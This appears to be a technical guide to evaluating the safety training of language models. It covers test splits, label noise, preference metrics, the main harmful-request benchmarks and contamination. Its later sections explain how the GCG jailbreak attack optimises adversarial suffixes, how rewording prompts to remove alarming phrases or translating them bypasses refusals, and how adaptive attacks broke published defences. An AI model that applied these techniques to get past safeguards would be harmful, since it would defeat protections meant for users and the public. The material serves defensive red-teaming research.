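For programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues could count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test item. Harmful requests have no criterion that clear. An evaluator who deletes every paraphrase will also delete many of the most common requests, so the test set will no longer resemble the training source. It is probably better to group the paraphrases and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

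### Keeping a validation set

Developers need a separate validation set for the many choices they make during training, such as when to stop. Kumar and colleagues, for example, used theirs only to choose the number of stages in the staged methods.

Making such choices on the test set inflates the final score. With 2,185 test pairs and an accuracy near 86%, the choice of pairs alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.4 points better than it is. In practice, all the settings are tested on the same pairs, so their errors partly coincide and the inflation is smaller. But the methods in the worked example were so close on preference accuracy that even a small inflation could change their ranking.

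The evaluator should run the test once, after every choice is final. If the developers change the model in response to the result, the test set becomes a validation set and the next version needs new prompts.

### Checking the labels

The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF show that a preferred response can be unsafe. The problem also appears in the medical comparisons that *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) covers. There, the preferred answer rated no higher than the rejected one on a given safety criterion in 39% to 46% of votes, and in 19.8% of votes it rated no higher on any criterion.

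Evaluators should label each response for safety separately, keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and check a sample by hand. If a share e of the test labels are still the wrong way round, a model that ranks a share a of the pairs correctly will get a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

provided that the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors. With 10% of labels inverted, a model that is right on 95% of pairs scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 90%.

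Inverted labels don't affect a test in which the model writes its own answers, because the test uses only the prompts. The prompts do need to be harmful, since harmless ones lower the harmful response rate without showing that the model is safe.

### Why ranking and writing differ

The evaluator can now measure preference accuracy, the harmful response rate, or both. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of preference accuracy. Ranking accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues used, compares the raw probabilities of the two responses. Reward accuracy compares how much training has changed each probability relative to the frozen copy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more useful in practice because the model draws its answers from the raw probabilities.

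But raw probabilities favour short responses, since each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. That can make a safety test too easy, because the safe response is often a short refusal. Suppose a model starts to refuse 30% of the time and starts to comply 70% of the time:

- The refusal in the test pair has 20 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its total probability is 0.3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.04.
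- The harmful answer in the pair has 200 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. Its total probability is 0.7 × 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

The model ranks the refusal higher by a factor of about 10¹⁸, so the pair counts as correct. But the model still gives a harmful answer 70% of the time if every answer that starts by complying is harmful.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO itself has a related weakness. Its loss gives every token equal weight, although the first few tokens largely determine how the rest of the answer goes. When they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, one model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (how often a judge prefers its answers to a baseline's) rose from 12.9% to 24.7%. AlpacaEval 2 tests general instructions, so the effect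 on refusals could be larger or smaller.

DPO can also make a model less safe while its ranking improves. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely. An invented example, with probabilities far larger than those of real responses, shows how:

| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal in the pair | 2% | 0.1% |
| The harmful answer in the pair | 1% | 0.0001% |
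| All other refusals | 58% | 29.9% |
| All other harmful answers | 39% | 70% |

The refusal in the pair goes from twice as likely as the harmful answer to 1,000 times as likely. With β at 0.1, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.43, but the harmful response rate rises from 40% to 70%.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this effect in real models. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts and by a similar amount on held-out prompts. The preferred responses still had higher probabilities than the rejected ones, so preference accuracy would have given little warning.

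The refusal rate fell largely because the responses in each pair were too similar. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another much like it. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses, as scored from the model's internal representations, the refusal rate did not fall. They don't claim that the effect is universal, and Kumar and colleagues' filter removes the kind of pair most likely to cause it.

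Preference accuracy also depends heavily on the starting model. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with DPO. At the point where the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that it had ranked wrongly at the start. They proved that if the starting model gives the rejected response eᶜ times the probability of the preferred one, DPO corrects the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls to

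$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

or below. With β at 0.1 and c at 50, which is plausible for responses of several hundred tokens, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.007. Evaluators should therefore measure preference accuracy before training too, to see how much of the final score the model started with.

### Choosing the metric

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a theoretical reason to grade the answers a model writes. They set two conditions for a measure based on preference data: it should rise when the model's answer is more likely to be preferred, and it should weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both. Preference accuracy fails the second condition because it uses fixed responses that the model may almost never write. The harmful response rate weights answers by how often the model writes them,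 though it is not a win rate because the judge labels answers one at a time.

Preference accuracy is still useful for monitoring a training run. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

The evaluator should report the final result as the harmful response rate on held-out prompts, using the same judge and sampling settings as on the external benchmark. Otherwise a change of metric could cause a gap between the two tests, as it may have in the worked example.

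### How far a same-source split can flatter

Even a carefully built held-out set shares its sources with the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this can affect test results for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and compared three tests.

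In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the pooled data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The second test used the official held-out sets that some of the datasets provide. The third was leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which tests on each dataset after training on all the others. For a detector based on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC for distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones was

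- 0.996 in cross-validation
- 0.997 on the held-out test sets
- 0.912 with whole datasets left out.

With three other language models, the drop from cross-validation to leaving datasets out was 8.0 to 16.5 points. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower, depending on the dataset, when Fomin left that dataset out of training.

One likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the source of a prompt was enough to label it. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin also examined the 50 internal features that mattered most to a detector. Leaving out one of the datasets could cut a feature's weight by more than half or reverse its sign for 28% of these features on Llama and 44% on the larger Gemma-3-27B. But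 removing these features from the Llama detector lowered its AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

These detectors label prompts and don't write answers, so the 8-point drop doesn't estimate how much a chat model's harmful response rate would change. But testing a chat model on a random split has the same weakness, because it can't show whether the model relies on cues specific to its data sources. For example, a chat model might learn to refuse the phrasing of one dataset.

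Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that writes answers, though on reasoning problems. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half used for training and the held-out half, but stayed flat on a related benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark.

A safety method can do better on prompts from other sources than on held-out prompts from the same source as its training data. Li and colleagues built a method that adjusts a model's activations to make it safer, and tested it on their 2,000 held-out prompts and on prompts from four other sources. For two of the three models, the number of unsafe outputs fell by a larger percentage on the other sources than on the held-out prompts.

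Leaving out each dataset in turn means training a new model for every dataset, which takes minutes for a simple classifier but can require an impractical amount of compute for a language model. Leaving out only one source takes less compute. For instance, Kumar and colleagues could have trained on PKU-SafeRLHF alone and tested on HH-RLHF.

### Reading the score

A low harmful response rate on held-out prompts is evidence of safety only for prompts from the same sources. A high rate shows that the model fails on the kind of request it was trained to handle, which is enough to establish that it is unsafe without an external benchmark or attack. Low preference accuracy is less conclusive, since Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets for several released chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat.

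The held-out test is needed even when an external benchmark has already exposed a problem, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the model does much better on the held-out prompts than on the benchmark, its developers should look for more varied training prompts. If it does about as badly on both, it never learned the behaviour reliably, and its developers can then test it on the training prompts. Few failures there would mean that it had memorised those prompts, while many would mean that the training had barely worked.

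## Choosing an external benchmark

Evaluators can usually use an existing external benchmark. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of state-of-the-art models by March 2024. A published benchmark saves work and allows comparison with other studies, but it may overlap with the training data or be too easy.

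### What the five benchmarks contain

Five sets of harmful requests from 2023 and 2024 are common choices, and their makers built them for different purposes. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) compiled AdvBench to test GCG, the attack they introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built HEx-PHI to measure how much safety a model loses when users train it further.

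Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed *HarmBench* as a common standard for comparing attacks and defences. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) aimed to measure how useful a model's answers to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) are. Of the three benchmarks, only *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) was designed mainly to measure refusal.

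| Benchmark | Prompts | Harm types | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | Broad mix | A language model; all are commands |
| HEx-PHI (2023) | 330 | 11, with 30 prompts each | Earlier datasets, adapted to Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510, of which 400 are text only | 7 | The researchers, guided by four companies' usage policies |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | 6, with at least 50 prompts each | 70% new, the rest from earlier datasets |
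| SORRY-Bench (2024) | 440, plus 8,800 rewordings | 44, with 10 prompts each | Ten earlier datasets and new prompts, all phrased as commands |

The main argument for using AdvBench is that so many papers report results on it. But its prompts are repetitive, and many ask for information that is easy to find. In a small test by Mazeika and colleagues, one of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and found them for half.

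HarmBench has the most carefully selected prompts. It leaves out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, so a harmful answer is more likely to be a real failure. Of its text prompts, 200 are self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 are "contextual", which means they include a passage for the model to work on. The contextual prompts probably differ most from ordinary safety training data. Google searches helped with none of the 20 contextual prompts tried in the same test, and attacks succeeded on contextual prompts considerably more often than on the others. An evaluator who runs only the self-contained prompts loses the advantage of that difference from training data, because HarmBench modelled those prompts on AdvBench and one similar dataset.

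The prompts in StrongREJECT are distinct, specific and answerable, but Souly and colleagues kept only those that the latest models from the major providers already refused. This selection nearly guarantees a low harmful response rate for those models, and probably for their successors. The benchmark is more informative about a model newly trained to refuse.

HEx-PHI covers each of its categories equally and is based on rules that companies have published. Its prompts also differ in style from AdvBench's short commands. *No Two Devils Alike*, a 2024 paper on fine-tuning attacks, reports that most HEx-PHI prompts have several sentences and mixed intentions, which can make a failure harder to interpret.

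SORRY-Bench covers harm types in the most detail. Xie and colleagues examined ten earlier datasets and found that requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. However, many developers allow some of SORRY-Bench's categories, such as legal advice. A model that answers those requests may be following its developer's policy, so the evaluator should leave out any category that the policy permits.

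### How recent models score

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, ran ten models released between 2024 and 2026 on three of the benchmarks, after removing near-duplicates from AdvBench. Six of the models had these harmful response rates on the original prompts:

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench (self-contained) | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
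| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 (non-reasoning) | 17.9% | 36.0% | 20.5% |

AdvBench and StrongREJECT can still identify a weak model, but they no longer distinguish between most of the better ones. Gemini 3 Pro gets an almost perfect score on StrongREJECT but gives a harmful answer to one in nine HarmBench prompts.

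SORRY-Bench left more room for scores to improve when it came out. An earlier version of GPT-4o complied with 30% of its requests, and 27 of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested complied with 20% to 50%. Part of the difference comes from the permitted categories. Recent studies tend to run HEx-PHI on models that researchers have deliberately retrained or jailbroken, as in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), so their results are a poor guide to how released models would score.

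### External to what?

A benchmark is external only relative to a particular training set, so one study can train on the same prompts that another uses as an external test. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench as an external benchmark, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) also uses it only for evaluation. But *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) describes training on 250 AdvBench requests and testing on HarmBench. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, also used HarmBench as the out-of-distribution test, after training on the BeaverTails dataset.

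*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) draws the training prompts for a defence from several datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, so neither benchmark is external for that defence. A score on either would be a held-out result only if the test prompts were not among the training prompts.

The benchmarks also overlap. About 10% of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. *HarmRLVR* (2025) reports that HEx-PHI adapts examples from AdvBench and from Anthropic's red-team data, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts are identical to prompts in its source datasets, but its makers rewrote prompts as commands, so others may be paraphrases. A developer who trains on AdvBench has therefore partly trained on at least two other benchmarks.

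In the worked example, HEx-PHI's origins may make it less independent of the safety training than AdvBench is, because Anthropic published its red-team data alongside HH-RLHF, one of the two sources of Kumar and colleagues' training pairs. Their classifier also distinguished HEx-PHI from the training prompts less well than it did the other benchmarks, though only slightly.

### Checking for contamination

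A benchmark is contaminated if it, or something derived from it, influenced the model before the test. An evaluator should look for contamination in four places.

- **The training prompts.** A search for identical text is the minimum. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* reports no AdvBench training request that duplicates a HarmBench prompt, but it does report related intents and so does not claim full independence. *HARC* (2026) similarly states that PKU-SafeRLHF shares topics, but no exact prompts, with its test sets. Shared topics are unavoidable, and paraphrases are what the evaluator most needs to find and remove.
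- **The reward model.** If a reward model learned from answers to HarmBench prompts, training on its scores fits the language model to HarmBench indirectly, even if the language model never saw a prompt. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) avoids a similar problem by training its auxiliary models on a dataset that it uses for nothing else.
- **The judge.** Souly and colleagues trained one version of their judge partly on answers to StrongREJECT prompts, and Xie and colleagues did the same with SORRY-Bench. This should make the judge more accurate on its own benchmark. It becomes a problem if the same judge also scored answers during training or filtered the training data, as GPT-4o-mini did in the worked example.
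- **Checkpoint selection.** Developers who save several versions of a model and keep the one with the best AdvBench score have turned AdvBench into a validation set. HarmBench has an official split for this reason, with 100 prompts for validation and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on the test prompts or on prompts with the same meaning.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is a good example of how to keep training, validation and test prompts separate. Its training prompts come from AdvBench and two other datasets, its validation prompts from HarmBench's validation split, and its test prompts from HarmBench's test split and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The researchers removed every instruction that appeared in more than one set.

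### When the training data is unknown

Most of these checks require access to the training data, which many developers don't publish. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so the pretraining or safety training data of later models may well include it. This could raise or lower their refusal rates on AdvBench, because safety training would pair the prompts with refusals, but papers about attacks sometimes print harmful answers to them.

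If the starting model's training data is unknown, the evaluator can say only that the benchmark is external to the new safety training. Kumar and colleagues' results need this qualification because the original safety training of their three models may have included AdvBench prompts. If DPO restored some of those old refusals, the AdvBench results would overstate how well the new training generalises.

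Running the benchmark before and after the new training shows how much the model changed, though it can't rule out this kind of revival. The evaluator can check more directly by writing new prompts that match the old ones in style, harm type and difficulty. If the model gives harmful answers to the new prompts much more often than to the old ones, it probably saw the old ones in training. The evaluator could also start from a model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, and search that data for the benchmark.

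### Near-duplicates inside a benchmark

A benchmark can contain fewer distinct tests than its size suggests, even if it is free of contamination. Golchin and Wetter turned each prompt into a vector and compared all pairs by cosine similarity. Over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to at least one other prompt at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99.

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench did much better than AdvBench, with 84% of its self-contained prompts unique at the same threshold.

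The comparison with GSM8K may exaggerate the problem. Maths problems tend to be longer and full of names and numbers, while short commands with the same opening can have similar vectors even when the requests are different. Golchin and Wetter chose an encoder that should reduce this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

Still, AdvBench is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that answers only those has a harmful response rate of 4.6%, and a little extra training on that topic could bring the rate to zero. The simplest remedy is to keep one prompt from each group of near-duplicates. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, this left Golchin and Wetter with 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

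### When the alarming words are gone

Golchin and Wetter mainly criticize the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, which they argue rely on overtly alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", that real wrongdoers would avoid. To measure the effect, they had a language model reword every prompt to remove such phrases but keep its harmful aim. They then compared how often the ten models gave harmful answers to each version.

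| Benchmark | Mean rate, original wording | Mean rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Each prompt was reworded once, without feedback from the model under test. The rates on the reworded prompts are therefore closer to results on a new external benchmark than to results from a search for each model's weaknesses, although the rewording was designed to avoid refusals.

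Grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers, which is a reason for caution. An answer to an original prompt counted as harmful if it was unsafe, while an answer to a reworded prompt also had to be of practical use for the original aim. The extra condition made little difference, because nearly all the unsafe answers met it. Three human experts labelled 100 answers, and their majority verdict on safety matched GPT-5.1's for 90. Even if GPT-5.1 wrongly called one in ten of all answers harmful, the harmful rate for reworded AdvBench prompts would still be about 78%.

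It is harder to say whether the reworded prompts ask for the same thing, because the rewording can also move a request into a fictional setting. Some requests remain just as harmful there, such as one for working instructions for a weapon. Others become less harmful, such as a request for a hateful text about an invented people, which attacks nobody until someone substitutes a real group.

Fictional requests also have more innocent uses, such as writing novels and designing games, and HarmBench excluded requests for having such uses. A developer might reasonably want a model to answer some of them. Golchin and Wetter tried to allow for this by having the judge compare each answer with the aim of the original request and rate it as safer if that aim had been lost. Their human check covered the answers, but they report no separate check that each reworded request was equivalent to its original.

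The wording and the setting changed together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. When Xie and colleagues rephrased SORRY-Bench prompts as role play, which is similar but not identical to a fictional setting, GPT-4o's compliance rose by only 5 percentage points. Adding persuasive arguments raised it by 52 to 65 points. A fictional setting alone may therefore not explain GPT-4o's rise from 0% to 81% on AdvBench, though the two studies used different prompts, judges and versions of the model.

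AdvBench and HarmBench were compiled as targets for attacks, which are supposed to disguise the requests. The complaint that their prompts are unrealistically blunt therefore applies only when an evaluator runs them unmodified and takes a low compliance rate as evidence that the model would also refuse a carefully worded request.

A low compliance rate on unmodified prompts shows that the model refuses openly harmful requests of the kinds in the benchmark. Not every model does, as Grok 4's results show. But unmodified prompts don't test disguised requests, other languages or longer contexts. Translating SORRY-Bench into Tamil, for example, raised the compliance of Llama 3 8B by 33 points. *SG-Bench*, which covers 13 models, reports that safety depends heavily on the type of prompt, such as whether it includes worked examples.

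### Adding a second benchmark

A second benchmark is most useful when it differs from the first. AdvBench and HarmBench, in their original wording, rank Golchin and Wetter's ten models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. HarmBench gives higher rates, but an evaluator who only wanted to know which model was safest would have learned little from running both.

Changing the style of a benchmark's prompts can reverse a comparison between models, even when the underlying requests are meant to be the same. The rank correlation between models' results on the original and reworded versions of AdvBench is only 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash ties for the lowest rate on the original prompts, at 0%, and has the highest on the reworded ones, at 95.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 moves from seventh place to first.

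The types of harm a benchmark covers also affect its results. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes models that behaved safely on AdvBench after further training but gave harmful answers to other plain requests. The researchers therefore built DirectHarm4, with 100 requests in each of four categories that had drawn harmful answers more easily. Because of this selection, rates of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 will tend to be high, just as those on StrongREJECT will tend to be low. Neither benchmark's rate estimates how often a model would give harmful answers to harmful requests in general.

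If two benchmarks differ in both style and harm types, low compliance rates on both support a broader claim than a low rate on either alone. But if the rates disagree, the evaluator can't tell which difference is responsible. SORRY-Bench includes a version of every prompt phrased as a question, so an evaluator can change the style while keeping the harm types fixed. Across the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested this way, the question form changed compliance by −13 to +2 points.

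Both versions of SORRY-Bench plus HarmBench's contextual prompts would be a sensible choice for models trained mostly on questions, like those in the worked example. The evaluator should report each rate separately, because an average of 2% and 40% would not describe the model's behaviour on either set of prompts.

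## Running a white-box attack and judging its strength

GCG, an attack Zou and colleagues introduced with AdvBench, is a common white-box test of safety training. It is fairly easy to run because the code is public, but it is harder to tell whether a low attack success rate comes from a robust model or a weak search.

### How GCG works

GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and changes the string step by step until the model complies. To choose between strings, Zou and colleagues score each one by the probability that the model starts its answer with a fixed opening that agrees to help and restates the request. This score is quick to compute, and a model that starts this way usually goes on to give the harmful answer (a later section explains why).

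If x is the request with the string added and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

so a lower loss means a more probable opening. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because a request has many possible harmful answers and the model may be unlikely to write any particular one. The opening restates the request to keep the search on topic. If the target were a single word of agreement, the search might find a string that makes the model drop the request and agree to something harmless.

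The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the input. An attacker can make tiny changes to the pixels of an image, but can only replace one token with another, which is a large jump. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements, then runs the model to find out what each one really does. Each step goes as follows:

1. Use the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacement tokens for each position in the string.
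2. Pick 512 single-token replacements at random from these lists.
3. Run the model on all 512 resulting strings and compute the loss for each.
4. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token string has about two million possible single-token replacements. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the model evaluates a tenth of them.

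The usual budget, as in the worked example, is a 20-token string, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 evaluations per request. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes 2NL arithmetic operations. By this estimate, the usual budget comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per request for a model with 8 billion parameters and a 100-token input.

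Small differences in the search can greatly change how many failures an attack finds. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same as GCG but tests replacements at only one position per step. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates and had each find one string for Llama 2 7B Chat. GCG's string worked on 84% of new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%, so an evaluator who had only AutoPrompt would have found fewer than half as many failures.

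### Direct, transferred and adaptive attacks

A direct attack optimises its strings on the model under test. A transfer attack, like GCG in the worked example, optimises them on another model, so they may fail only because they were specific to that model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that strings transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

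Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The strings succeeded on 99% of requests to that model and 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. The researchers did not report a direct GCG attack on Qwen3-8B, so readers can't tell how much of the drop is due to robustness.

Optimising for longer can make transfer worse. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, attack success on other models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, although the loss on the source models did not go back up.

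A direct attack can still be poorly suited to the model. If a filter screens the model's inputs, the attack string must also get past the filter. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may never begin with the opening that standard GCG targets. An adaptive attack changes the objective or the search method to suit the defence.

### One string for each request or one for all

GCG can search for a separate string for each request or for a single string that works on many. Zou and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 7B Chat. Separate strings succeeded on 56% of requests, while a single string optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of those and 84% of new ones.

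A perfect search would find the reverse, because the best string for one request must work at least as well on that request as any shared string does. The samples of requests differed, but all came from AdvBench, so the 56% was probably far below what the best individual strings could have achieved.

A high success rate with individual strings shows that someone willing to run a search for each request can break the model. A shared string that works on new requests is more worrying because one person can find it and anyone can copy it. If the search finds no shared string, the model may still be vulnerable to individual ones.

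### Budget and restarts

Evaluators often reduce GCG's budget to save compute. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, or 8% of the usual number of evaluations. The attack's success rate on AdvBench was 62.6% for a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for one with a billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

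Tan and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness in larger models, probably because the loss is harder to minimise. But strings that break GPT-OSS-20B could be just as common as for smaller models, and only harder to find with 20,000 evaluations.

Results from Ehghaghi and colleagues support this second reading. GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models to 73% on the largest. The rate for JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made disguises such as role play, fell only from 99% to 94%.

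Breaking a defended model can take much more than the usual attack budget. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tests defences on the deliberately simple task of never writing the word "purple". Breaking some of the defended models took attack strings of up to 300 tokens, up to 3,000 steps and sometimes a hand-written starting string.

A greedy search can get stuck, and restarting it with a new random seed may lead it elsewhere. Tan and colleagues ran the attack ten times per request and reported the average. An average of 4% for GPT-OSS-20B could mean that the attack succeeded on the same 4% of requests in every run, or that it succeeded on different requests each time, up to 40% in total. Evaluators should also report how many requests the attack succeeded on in at least one run, and use the same number of runs for every model they compare.

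### Requests, system prompt and chat template

The attack success rate also depends on the requests. With the same settings, Tan and colleagues succeeded on 12.3% of harmful coding requests to GPT-OSS-20B, three times the AdvBench rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, for one model under the JailBroken attack, the compute needed to succeed on half the requests varied about fivefold between harm categories. Evaluators should run every attack on the same requests, and also run those requests without an attack, so readers can see how much the attack adds.

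A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, in which special markers defined by the chat template separate the turns. A system prompt from the developer often comes before the user's message. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for running attacks, lists non-standard templates among the common faults in existing software. It also warns that a model trained to resist attacks under one system prompt may be less safe under another. Evaluators should use the template and system prompt that users will face, and save the complete input, since some templates insert the current date.

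GCG searches over tokens, but users send text. Some token sequences can't come from any text, because the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) would split the same characters differently. If an evaluator feeds such a sequence directly to the model, the attack may succeed with an input that no user could send.

The usual check converts the attack string to text and back to see whether its tokens change, but it misses changes where the string meets the request or the template. In 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation caught 2% more token sequences that no text could produce, and affected 94% of the runs. Fixing this and related faults raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% with the same model and requests, so software faults can make a model look more robust than it is, as well as less.

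### How weak attacks give false passes

When a search fails to find a successful string, the model refuses and the evaluator records a safe answer, even if such a string exists. Research on image classifiers has a long record of such false passes. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), re-testing more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard attack, gave lower robustness in all but one case, often by over 10 points.

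Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in language models. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, had typically used fixed lists of old attack prompts, or generic methods such as GCG with small budgets and no adaptation to the defence.

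The 12 defences include special system prompts, further training, filters and hidden checks. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material such as a web page take over the model. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with over 500 human participants, choosing the method they thought most likely to work against each defence.

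The defence most relevant to safety training is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The adaptive attack succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, let through 71% of attacks.

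We can't use these rates to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. But they show that the near-zero rates were misleading. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### No standard attack

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text, but their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence.

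Even the better automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used missed weaknesses. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%. A case counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, so the gap partly reflects the number of people trying. Nasr and colleagues conclude that surviving automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

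Evaluators of image classifiers have a more dependable tool, AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it as an ensemble of four attacks that need no tuning, one of which does not use the model's gradients. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack alters images enough that the attack is easy to detect.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues that jailbreak testing has no standard attack. It says that such an attack would have to work without access to the weights, handle any combination of model and filters, and use little compute, and that no existing method does all three. The paper offers its own attack as a step towards a standard, so its judgement of the others involves a conflict of interest. But its claim about gradient methods agrees with that of Nasr and colleagues.

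Text is discrete, which is part of the difficulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that in earlier robustness research, white-box attacks could generally break an undefended model completely, whatever its size. If an attack failed on such a model, evaluators could blame the attack, but a failure on a language model is harder to interpret.

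Published attacks can also be improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents recombined and tuned existing white-box methods and reached 80% success against a safety classifier. The best of 33 published methods reached 48% with the same compute.

### Checking the attack

The evaluator can't prove that an attack was strong enough, but four checks can expose one that wasn't.

As a positive control, the same code and settings should break a model that others have already broken. Zou and colleagues succeeded on 99 of 100 requests to Vicuna-7B, for instance, so a much lower rate there would suggest a fault. Ehghaghi and colleagues reached 100% with all three of their attacks on the base version of Tulu 3, which has had no safety training. That is a less demanding control because such a model may answer many harmful requests without an attack. A good control model refuses the requests on their own and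 complies under attack. The control shows only that the attack works, and a model that is harder to break may need a larger attack budget.

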